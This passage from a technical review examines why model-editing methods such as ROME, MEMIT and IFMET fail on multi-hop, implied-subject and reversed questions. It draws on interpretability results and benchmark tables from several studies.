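| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
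| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |

Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, and keeping only the cases in which the added text made an edited model give the old answer. The figures therefore show how widely the editors share this weakness on cases chosen to expose it, not how often edits fail in general.

All three kinds of text also contain the old answer, so the model might be copying it. Gu and colleagues provide a partial check with multiple-choice questions, again on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The options included the model's original answer and the edit's new answer, and the table shows how often the model chose the new one.

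| Text before the question | Unedited model | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% |
| Passage supporting the original answer | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Passage supporting a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| Passage supporting the new answer | 88.5% | 93.5% |

AlphaEdit dropped 26 points when the model read a passage about a third answer, and 74 when the passage was about the original answer. So conflicting text of any kind weakens the edit, and text that supports the old fact weakens it far more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the third answer wasn't among the options the model could choose. The last row is also a reason for caution about the whole approach, because an unedited model will usually drop its own answer for one that a passage supports. A return to "Madrid" after reading about Madrid could therefore happen without any leftover knowledge of the old fact.

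Cao and colleagues tested resistance to doubt with prompts that separate these effects a little further. One prompt says that the new answer must be wrong but doesn't name the old one. Another also states the old fact. After ROME edits, LLaMA2-7B kept the new answer in 3% of cases with the first prompt and 41% with the second. For GPT2-XL, the figures were 36% and 7%. Evidently, a prompt can make a model abandon the new answer without naming the old one, although the model may just be following the prompt's claim that the new answer is wrong.

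Gu and colleagues also edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to one answer, then to another, then back to the first. AlphaEdit's score for the first answer was 79.4% after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. If each edit overwrote the previous one, the two scores should have been about the same. It seems more likely that the edits accumulate and interfere with each other, although three thousand edits could also have damaged the model in other ways.

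### Later attention heads carry the old answer

To trace how the added text brings back the old answer, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without that text and copied internal vectors from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Vectors copied at the last subject token mattered in the earlier layers, where they made the new answer less probable. Vectors copied at the end of the prompt mattered in the later layers, where they made the old answer more probable than the new one.

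Results from the logit lens were similar. The added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, mainly in layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. But the old answer didn't build up there to replace it, and ranked below the new answer throughout the earlier layers. Within the limits of the logit lens, the edit seems to have displaced the old answer at the position where it acts, even when the model ends up giving that answer.

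The old answer appeared later, in the output of certain attention heads at the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent of these heads in ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editors, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points and the new answer's rose by 3 to 14. If the two answers were only competing with each other, most of the lost probability should have gone to the new one.

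These heads may get the old answer from their own weights, if those weights link Spain to Madrid as Geva and colleagues found for some heads in unedited models. Xie and colleagues found evidence for this by breaking each head's output matrix into separate directions. In some heads, the directions that did most to promote the old answer were often enough on their own to identify it. Removing the top 5% of directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%.

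This shows that the heads can write "Madrid" into the residual stream, but a head that copied the word from the added text would also need this ability. The selection also favoured directions that raise the old answer, so it isn't surprising that these directions correspond to "Madrid". A simple follow-up would be to stop these heads from attending to the added text. If they still produced "Madrid", it would have to come from the model's own knowledge.

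### Erasing what is left

If leftover knowledge causes chains to fail, then erasing it should help. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, tested this with a method called KELE. They first defined a Retain Score for how strongly an edited model still favours the old object on the edited question:

Retain Score = (score of the old object − average score of all tokens) / standard deviation

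After ROME edits to GPT-J, many old objects still scored 5 to 10 standard deviations above the average token, compared with roughly 10 to 15 before editing. ROME had lowered the scores of the old answers as well as raising those of the new ones. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model still stores the old fact. A question about a capital raises the scores of cities in general, so Madrid would score above the average token even in a model that had never linked it to Spain. Comparing Madrid with other cities would be a fairer test.

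GPT-J gave the original answer more often and the correct answer less often on *MQuAKE* questions with higher Retain Scores. Part of this pattern could arise because Zhang and colleagues scored each question by adding up the scores of all its edited facts. Questions with more edits would tend to have higher scores and also be harder. That could explain the drop in correct answers, but it less easily explains the rise in original ones.

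KELE changes ROME's search for the new value. The search still makes "Hartford" more probable, but it must now also lower the score of "Madrid" whenever "Madrid" is among the few highest-scoring tokens. A setting called k controls how far "Madrid" must fall. These results are averages on 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases over three prompt styles, one of which lets the model write out its reasoning.

| Model | Editor | Correct answers | Original answers |
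|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-J | KELE | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | KELE | 12.0% | 17.2% |

The gain on GPT-J is large, but erasure wasn't the only difference between the methods. On this benchmark, KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J and layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, while ROME kept its usual settings, which edit an earlier layer. Depth could matter a great deal for chains. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* argues that the second step of a chain needs its fact at a later layer than the first step does. It proposes writing the new fact into several layers from the 5th to the 20th, without any erasure.

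Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing different erasure strengths. As the erasure strength k increased, GPT-J gave fewer original answers, but correct answers peaked at k = 1, near the bottom of the range, and then levelled off or declined. Mild erasure may therefore help a little, but suppressing "Madrid" harder only replaces one wrong answer with another, much as switching off attention heads did in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Since erasing the old fact so rarely produces the new answer, interference from the old fact can't be the main obstacle.

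### Attention promotes the new answer

So far, most of the evidence for suppression concerns what happens when an edit fails. Cao and colleagues looked at how successful edits change the model's output. For each attention block and MLP, they measured how much its output c changes the log-probability of an answer y when the model adds it to the residual stream h:

contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

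If adding an attention block's output doubles the probability of "Hartford", the block's contribution is log 2, or about 0.69. Contributions were compared before and after about 50 successful edits for each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights.

All four methods gave a similar pattern. Attention in the middle-to-late layers did the most to raise the new answer's score, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers lowered the old answer's score. On LLaMA2-7B, MLPs also raised the new answer's score somewhat. So the new answer's score rises and the old answer's also falls, as the suppression account predicts.

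With ROME and MEMIT, attention was almost certain to play a large role, because these methods write at the subject's position while Cao and colleagues measured contributions at the end of the prompt. The same pattern appeared with in-context editing, which can't have overwritten anything. It probably reflects how a model comes to give one answer instead of another, whatever caused the change, and we can't infer from it what a weight edit did to the old fact.

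Cao and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect without changing any weights. They built on *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which edits the model's vectors while it runs. SAKE collects the final-layer vector at the end of many prompts about the fact, with and without added text that makes the model give the new answer. It then fits a map, m(h) = Ah + b, that makes the vectors from prompts without the added text resemble those from prompts with it. SAKE applies the map when a new prompt is similar enough to the ones used for fitting.

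In a version called MEGA, Cao and colleagues applied such maps across a range of middle-to-late layers, at the points where attention's output joins the residual stream. Both methods did much better than ROME on chains with an implied subject, where ROME had scored 0.00 and 0.04.

| Model | Method | The edit itself | Chains from the new object | Chains with an implied subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
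| GPT2-XL | SAKE (final layer) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| GPT2-XL | MEGA (layers 31–47) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SAKE (final layer) | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MEGA (layers 13–31) | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

SAKE gets most of this improvement on GPT2-XL, and nearly all of it on LLaMA2-7B, by acting only on the final layer, after attention has finished. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that attention was the bottleneck. Both methods also had an advantage over ROME. For each edit, the data for fitting MEGA's maps included 100 paraphrases and ten prompts about logical implications of the new fact, while ROME's search includes no implication prompts. Some of the improvement on chains may come from fitting on those prompts.

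The steering results show only that a model can produce the new answer to these questions when the change acts at the end of the prompt, where it doesn't depend on a matching key at the subject's name. This supports the narrow-mapping account, but it also fits the suppression account, since a change that acts late can override whatever the old fact contributes.

### What would separate the two accounts

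On both accounts, an edit adds something to a model that still contains the old fact, and edits should be reversible. Both also predict that the model will answer "Madrid" on the chain through Barcelona, so that output doesn't favour either explanation. According to Yao and colleagues, if the model works out "Spain" only after the edited layers, the edit has no effect and the model follows its old knowledge. On the suppression account, the model gives the old answer because nothing is suppressing the old fact.

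They differ on whether the new signal is present when a chain fails. If the edit is just a narrow mapping, the signal never arrives. If suppression is the main problem, the signal is there but loses to the old fact. An experiment could test this with two interventions on an edited model:

- **Supply the signal.** Find where the model represents Spain while answering the Barcelona question, and add the edit's shift there by hand.
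- **Silence the old fact.** Switch off the heads that promote "Madrid", using questions that don't contain the word, so that the heads can't be copying it.

| Supplying the signal gives "Hartford" | Silencing the old fact gives "Hartford" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit never reached the chain |
| No | Yes | The edit reached the chain but lost to the old fact |
| Yes | Yes | A weak signal arrived, and either kind of help is enough |
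| No | No, unless combined with the signal | The edit didn't arrive, and the old fact also competes |
| No | No, even when combined with the signal | The chain fails for another reason |

The test should use only chains the model could answer before the edit. It also needs a check, on a direct question, that the added shift works at the chosen layer, because ROME computes the shift for a different layer. None of the studies above combines the two interventions.

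Results from other editing methods suggest that the new fact doesn't reach the computation that needs it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines two-hop questions that fine-tuned models mostly get wrong. Fine-tuning and CaKE, Yao and colleagues' editing method, both scored about 0.3 on 213 of these questions per model. In Qwen2.5, the vector that should represent the bridge entity was as far from the new entity after the edit as before. If the new fact had been present but outcompeted by the old one, the vector should have moved at least part of the way toward the new entity.

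A new method called LEGIBLE did move this vector towards the new entity, starting at layer 8. The model edited with it also answered more of the questions correctly than the unedited model had with its original facts. These experiments didn't include ROME or MEMIT, but they suggest that when a chain fails, the first thing to check is whether the new fact entered it.

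## Why does the edited fact fail when its subject is only implied?

After the edit, a model can answer "Hartford" when a prompt names Spain and still answer "Madrid" when the prompt names only Barcelona. According to the third claim of the narrow-mapping account, the model gets Spain's capital in the second case from weights that the edit didn't change. Studies of unedited models show roughly where those weights are, and two studies have tried editing there.

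### The second step happens in later layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied how unedited models answer questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, before it can answer Yoko Ono. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on such questions, drawn from a set of 82,020.

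A technique called Patchscopes shows where each name first appears. It copies an internal vector from the question into a second prompt made up of short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied vector represents. This detects entities in early layers, where the logit lens usually misses them.

When a model answered correctly, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at the end of the first-step phrase ("the performer of Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, and the final answer at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5. In all six models, the predicted token was the top token in MLP outputs at the end of the prompt more often than in attention outputs there. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite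 for single facts in GPT-2 XL. So the second step may involve a new lookup at the end of the prompt, rather than attention copying an attribute from the subject.

If so, a model could know both facts and still fail because it works out the bridge entity too late. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*, on questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately:

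1. Run the question and save the vector at one position from a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and put the saved vector into the same position at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the vector passes through the layers in between a second time.

This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. These are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. Still, the model had already computed everything in the vector. The result fits the idea that earlier layers can look up facts that later layers can't.

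### The Barcelona question in an edited model

Suppose an editor has changed layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The model would then process "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" roughly as follows:

1. At "Barcelona", the early layers build up a representation of the city. The key is Barcelona's and not Spain's, so the edit adds little.
2. The model works out that the country is Spain, either at "Barcelona" or at "located". By then the vector has passed through most or all of the edited layers.
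3. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the final "is".
4. Later layers at that position look up the capital of Spain. Nobody has edited them, so they return Madrid.

The edited layers also process the final "is", but at that depth its vector doesn't yet represent Spain.

The timing may be closer than this outline suggests. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on two-step *MQuAKE* questions that GPT-J answered correctly. On average, the bridge entity first appeared at the subject's position around layer 4 and at the end of the prompt around layer 8. By those figures, Spain would often appear before the vector had passed through all the edited layers. However, Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where the model's description can mention the right entity by chance.

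Even if Spain appears early enough, it might not trigger the edit. The key depends on the whole vector, so a vector for "Barcelona, which is in Spain" could produce a very different key from a vector for "Spain". Comparing the keys at "Barcelona" and "located" with k* at each layer would show whether the edit fails because Spain appears too late or in the wrong form.

### Tracing the lookup in GPT-J

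Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Barcelona question, used the logit lens to look for the second step in GPT-J. At the end of two-step questions, the signal for the implied subject peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, the subject's signal had no such peak before the answer appeared. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the peaks show the layers where each signal was strongest but not how strong it was.

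They then tested whether the model used this signal. They changed the vector at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, so that the implied subject's tokens got the lowest possible score, with a correction to keep the answer's probability about the same. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less probable. Removing an unrelated word had no clear effect, and neither did removing the subject when the prompt had named it. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses "Spain" at the end of the prompt to get to "Madrid".

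The evidence that MLPs do the lookup is weaker. Zhang and colleagues removed the implied subject from each MLP's output and found that the same output then favoured the answer less, mainly in layers 17 to 21. But a lookup would take the subject, such as Spain, as its input, and they removed it from the output. Doing so could weaken the answer, Madrid, just because the two words have similar vectors.

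Two other studies point to MLPs in these layers. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, ranked GPT-J's MLP neurons by how strongly they activate neurons that favour the answer. Switching off the top 100 in layer 16 cut performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and doing the same in layer 18 cut it by 61.9%. Some of their layer numbers are doubtful, since they place other important neurons in layers 28 to 30 of a model with 28 layers. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large and found one group of important MLPs in layers 0 to 10 and another around layers 17 to 22.

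If the second step uses later layers, an edit to early layers should work when the edited fact is the first step and fail when it is the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with PMET, which edits layers 3 to 8, using about 300 two-step questions for each case. They scored the unedited model on the old answers and the edited model on the new ones.

| Prompt format | Edited fact | Unedited model | After PMET |
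|---|---|---|---|
| Question | First step | 50.62% | 64.29% |
| Question | Second step | 41.72% | 2.93% |
| Sentence to complete | First step | 20.31% | 43.37% |
| Sentence to complete | Second step | 18.63% | 4.60% |

General damage from the edit can't explain this pattern, because the edited model did better than the unedited one when the edited fact came first.

### Why a model might need the same fact twice

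Experiments on how models learn facts suggest that a model may have to store a fact such as Spain's capital in two places. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a transformer that learned single facts by looking them up in its lower layers, so its upper layers (6 to 8) only had to turn the result into an output. On two-step questions, the upper layers had to do the second lookup, which learning single facts had never taught them. The model therefore failed when it had learned the second fact only on its own.

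*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found much the same. Without written reasoning, models could use a fact as the first or second step of a two-step question only if it had appeared in that position during training. An ordinary language model was trained on plenty of text that combines Spanish cities with the Spanish capital, so it could have learned the old fact in both places, while an edit adds the new fact in only one.

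On this view, the failure isn't limited to methods that edit early MLPs. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts in separate documents, and the models completely failed to combine them without writing out the steps. Llama 3 8B Instruct sometimes succeeded when the two facts appeared together in one training document or in the prompt.

### Editing the later layers as well

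Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, edits each fact twice. The first edit is an ordinary PMET edit at "Spain". The second uses a two-step prompt that ends in the same fact, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and edits layers 16 to 20 at the prompt's last token. Zhang and colleagues took the first step of these prompts, such as the fact that Barcelona is in Spain, from Wikidata.

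The table shows how GPT-J performs on a subset of *MQuAKE* when the parts are removed one at a time, to test which ones matter. An edit counts as successful on its own prompt if the new object is more probable than the old one.

| Version | Multi-step questions | Edit prompt itself |
|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.94% | 88.21% |
| Full IFMET | 28.38% | 99.56% |
| No first stage | 23.14% | 66.59% |
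| Second stage uses single-fact prompts | 17.69% | 100.00% |
| Second stage doesn't edit at the last token | 18.12% | 88.21% |
| Second stage edits early layers | 15.07% | 99.56% |

Accuracy was 28.4% when the second stage edited the deeper layers. When it used the same two-step prompts to edit early layers, accuracy was 15.1%, slightly below PMET alone. On LLaMA-2, the corresponding figures were 28.4% and 15.3%. So the extra prompts help little unless they are used to edit later layers, as expected from the third claim. But editing later layers with an ordinary prompt also helped little, which is harder to interpret.

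IFMET's prompts have the same form as many of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues built the prompts only from types of relation that appear in *MQuAKE*, and their description doesn't mention excluding the facts that the test questions use as first steps. The second stage would therefore have raised the score whether it updated a general store of Spain's capital in the later layers or added another narrow mapping that responds to the end of questions shaped like "the capital of the country where X is located".

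Results by position give some reason to suspect the narrower explanation. Zhang and colleagues divided 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases by whether the edited facts came at the start, middle or end of the chain. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Answer given | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Unedited | 6.0% | 16.9% | 7.0% |
| New | After PMET | 12.1% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
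| New | After IFMET | 20.2% | 15.3% | 33.4% |
| Old | Unedited | 38.4% | 35.9% | 44.3% |
| Old | After PMET | 23.6% | 35.7% | 41.9% |
| Old | After IFMET | 20.2% | 34.3% | 24.3% |

IFMET helped most where the edited fact comes last, as it does in the second-stage prompts. It didn't help at all where the fact comes in the middle, although the model has to infer the subject there too. It also helped where the fact comes first, but that group includes cases with later facts edited, such as two-step questions with both facts changed, so the gain isn't clear evidence of broader learning. A better test would use one kind of first step for the edit and another for the questions, such as cities in Spain for the edit and Spanish citizens for the questions.

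The PMET rows are better evidence for the third claim than IFMET's improvement. When the edited fact came at the end of the chain, GPT-J edited with PMET gave the new answer no more often than the unedited model did by chance, and the old answer almost as often as before. If the new fact had reached the second step but been overridden by the old one, or had merely disrupted the chain, the old answer should have become noticeably less common, as it did when the edited fact came at the start.

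### Moving the edit through the network

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested the same idea without two-step prompts. He et al. used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers, then wrote the same fact into several layers at once. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second step in 359. The last column shows how often the model still preferred the correct answer for neighbouring subjects in a separate test on CounterFact.

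| Edited layers | Edited fact is first step | Edited fact is second step | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 16.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

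As the edit moved to later layers, accuracy fell when the edited fact was the first step and rose when it was the second. Late edits carry over poorly to any new wording, so the raw rise understates the benefit of editing later. Dividing two-step accuracy by each edit's success on direct rephrased questions gives about 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20. This rough correction suggests that layer 20 is a much better place to edit a fact used in the second step.

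The jump to 39.8% with six edited layers is less convincing, because the model also preferred the new object for 83% of questions about neighbouring subjects, as if it named Hartford as the capital of France or Italy too. A model that answers "Hartford" to most questions about capitals will get the Barcelona question right without connecting Barcelona to Spain. With six layers edited, the model's text also became far more repetitive.

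This explanation would also account for the lack of improvement when the edited fact was the first step, since the new object is then the wrong final answer. The model still answered 50.1% of the unedited first steps correctly, down from 74.9% with layer 5 alone, so it hadn't become completely indiscriminate. But without a control question, such as the capital of the country where Lyon is located, we can't tell how much of the 39.8% is reasoning and how much is leakage. The same control would be useful for IFMET, though that method did less damage to neighbouring subjects, where it scored 69.9% compared with PMET's 78.6%.

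### When the new object blocks the final answer

The third claim doesn't explain failures on prompts like "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". The prompt names Spain, so the edit should work, but the model edited with ROME at layer 5 answered only 28.3% of such chains correctly. When He and colleagues tested the second steps alone, the edited model answered 90.8% of them correctly, so missing knowledge of the second fact isn't the main reason for the failures.

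They suspected that the model was giving the edited object as its final answer, saying "Hartford" when it should have named Hartford's mayor. To check, they removed the first step's answer from the model's possible outputs and counted how many more questions the model got right.

| Edited layers | Correct answers | Correct after removing the first step's answer | Share of these that it had blocked |
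|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 69 | 113 | 38.9% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23 | 52 | 55.8% |

After an edit at layer 5, removing "Hartford" brought the model back almost to the unedited level. In most of the chains that the edit broke, the right answer was evidently the runner-up. An edit at layer 20 is different. Removing the new object recovered only two answers, so those chains must fail for another reason, most likely that the edit comes too late for a later step to use it. (The counts don't match the percentages in He and colleagues' main results. For example, 85 out of 240 is 35.4%, not 28.3%. The comparison within the table matters more than the exact rates.)

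This is the same mistake as answering "China" when asked for the currency of Thierry Mugler's home country, and it probably has the same cause. ROME writes a strong signal for the new object but no information about it.

PMET did much better on chains of this kind, scoring 64.3% after the edit, up from 50.6% before. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so it isn't clear why. PMET spreads its change over six layers, which may produce a less dominant signal than ROME's change to one. If so, blocking happens because the editor writes the new fact too strongly, and milder edits might avoid it.

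An edited model's score is also limited by how well the model could answer such questions before the edit. Unedited GPT-J answered about half of He and colleagues' questions correctly. Liu and colleagues' counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* imply that, when GPT-J could recall every individual fact needed for an *MQuAKE* question, it correctly answered 44% of two-step questions and 19% of four-step ones. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 59% and 41%.

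Two-step reasoning can be hard even when the model doesn't have to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. It then asked for a birth year that the models could work out only by combining a statement with a given year. No model reliably beat random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

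### Why published scores differ so much

Most of these studies use *MQuAKE* and GPT-J, but they report very different scores for the same editors. The table gives overall scores for questions of two to four steps.

| Study | How it tested the models | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Direct answers | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written reasoning | 18.1% | 12.3% |
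| Yang and colleagues | Written reasoning, only questions that the unedited model can answer | 35.0% | 38.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised PMET's score from 11.2% to 17.0%. Filtering the questions can matter more. The unedited GPT-J scored 98.4% on Yang and colleagues' questions but only 42.8% on Zhang and colleagues', so the first study had far fewer questions that the model couldn't answer even before editing. ROME succeeded on only 64.2% of Yang and colleagues' edit prompts, well below its usual rate, which suggests that the setups also differed in other ways.

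The mix of questions also affects the scores. With written reasoning, ROME scored 33.8% on two-step questions but 9.1% on three-step ones, and 23.8% with one edited fact but 2.6% with four. More than 60% of Zhang and colleagues' 3,000 cases have edits at the start of the chain, so an overall average is a poor measure of performance on implied subjects. Results still differ between papers when only two-step questions are compared. MEMIT scored 22.5% on these in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 35.5% in *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025).

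Some of the expected answers are also wrong when researchers apply many edits together. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that when all the edits in a standard set of 3,000 cases are applied at once, edits from other cases change the correct answer to 998 of them. An editor that carried through every change would therefore be marked wrong on a third of the cases. This makes comparisons within one study much safer than comparisons between studies for testing the third claim.

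### Memorised shortcuts

A model might also answer the Barcelona question without first identifying Spain. Barcelona and Madrid often appear together in text, so the model could have learned to link the question directly to "Madrid". Editing the fact about Spain's capital wouldn't change that link, even if the edit reached every layer.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*. In more than two-thirds of 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases, the first subject and the final answer appeared together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times.

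They then edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 and asked each question in three wordings. They attributed a failure to a shortcut when the model answered all the individual facts correctly, including the edited ones, but still gave the old final answer. With ROME and MEMIT, between 14.6% and 24.1% of cases had at least one such failure. But a model that goes from Barcelona to Spain, then finds Madrid in an unedited store of the second fact in its later layers, would produce the same pattern without taking a shortcut. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on how often shortcuts occur than to an estimate.

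In cases where the old answer persisted in all three wordings, the subject and answer tended to appear together more often. This fits the shortcut explanation, although old facts about well-known entities may also be harder to displace for other reasons.

Ju and colleagues also switched off the MLP neurons that mattered most for the old multi-step answer, in cases where the subject and answer appeared together more than 10 times. For MEMIT on LLaMA-2, old-answer failures fell from 29.3% to 22.1%, while cases with at least one correct answer rose only from 17.5% to 20.1%. The test doesn't show whether these neurons belong to a shortcut or to the ordinary second step. But the small gain suggests that removing the old answer isn't enough to produce the new one, as KELE's results also indicated.

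Shortcuts may matter more in longer chains. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions, the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 4 on average. The first bridge entity appeared later, around layer 6, at the subject's position. The order stayed the same after they filtered out doubtful readings. A model that recalls the final answer this early can hardly have worked through the steps in order. They did not find this reversed order in two-step questions.

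Biran and colleagues' results also suggest that shortcuts don't fully explain how models answer two-step questions. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the first subject or without the first relation, such as those where it could produce "Yoko Ono" from just "The spouse of Imagine is". Among the remaining questions, the bridge entity still tended to appear in earlier layers than the final answer.

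A direct test would compare first subjects that often appear with the old answer, such as Barcelona, with ones that rarely do, such as a small Spanish village. After changing Spain's capital from "Madrid" to "Hartford", researchers could ask the model for the capital of the country where each place is located, using a village for which the unedited model could answer. If shortcuts cause most of the failures, the edited model should answer "Hartford" more often for the village than for Barcelona. If an unedited lookup in later layers causes them, it should answer "Madrid" for both.

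## Why do reversed and logically dependent facts not follow?

Reversed questions fail for a simpler reason than the Barcelona question does. The prompt "The country whose capital city is Hartford is" contains only the new object, so the model could get to "Spain" only by using the edited fact backwards. ROME recorded its key at "Spain" and added nothing that responds to "Hartford". The edited layer therefore returns nearly the same values as before the edit, and the model continues with whatever it already associated with Hartford, most likely Connecticut.

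Other dependent facts are harder to explain, because many questions about them do name Spain. The edit reaches those questions, but the model still gets them wrong. The cause could be the edit, which writes only one object, or the way the model originally learned its facts. Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that both matter.

### Questions that name only the new object

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Jacques Thibodeau's 2022 demonstration that an editor has to change the two directions of a fact separately.

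Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured the failure with a benchmark called BAKE. One of its edits changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", and the reversed question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept an edit only if the unedited model gave the original answer to the reversed question, in this case London, so every model scores zero on these questions before editing. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B.

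| Editor | The edit itself | Paraphrases | Reversed question | Reversed, as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 92.71% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 92.81% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 91.41% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.41% | 89.98% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| In-context editing | 97.99% | 93.45% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The new answer wasn't a close second, either. After most edits, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of England stayed the same or fell, and the probability of "London" barely changed. This is what we would expect if the edit had no effect on how the model answers the prompt.

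Fine-tuning does just as badly on these questions, although it doesn't depend on a key recorded at the subject. The choice of key explains why ROME's edits can't change the model's answers to them, but removing that restriction doesn't guarantee better results.

The in-context result shows that LLaMA-3 can often reverse a fact given in its prompt. This task is easier because the prompt also contains the word the model needs to produce. Even so, the result rules out the idea that the model can't treat the two sentences as equivalent.

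The yes-or-no scores look better partly because of how the questions are worded. "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" names Paris, the edited subject, so the edit can affect the answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* raises the possibility that models also tend to answer yes. Xu and colleagues assumed the score before editing was zero without measuring it, but two unedited diffusion models answered yes to 30.6% and 18.2% of such questions. This tendency probably isn't the whole explanation for LLaMA-3. Its fine-tuned version answered yes only 9.37% of the time, and fine-tuning changed the diffusion models' rates by less than two points.

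### What one-way attention contributes

One-way attention might seem to be what makes facts one-directional. Diffusion language models make a useful comparison because their attention runs both ways.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* traced recall in one of them, LLaDA-8B, by hiding words and restoring internal vectors. The first attention layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words. When the prompt showed the object and hid the subject, the same process ran at the object's position. A model like this can therefore form a key at "Hartford" that already contains "capital", wherever the two words appear in the sentence.

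An ordinary edit still didn't reverse. The table shows how often two diffusion models preferred the edited answer to the old one on BAKE's reversed questions. (The scores don't start from zero because the unedited models sometimes preferred the edited answer already.)

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Key at the subject only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Keys at the subject and the new object | 42.0% | 73.0% |
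| Both, averaged over partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The fraction-of-shift formula explains this pattern. On reversed questions, the best-matching key in LLaDA received only 0.08 of the shift from an edit at the subject, compared with about 0.61 on paraphrases and about 0.03 on questions about other subjects, so 0.08 is close to no match. Adding a key at the new object raised the fraction for reversed questions to 0.56.

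Two-way attention changes what a key can contain, but Hartford's key still differs from Spain's. Park and Jo note that Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, whereas LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so earlier training with one-way attention can't explain the result for LLaDA.

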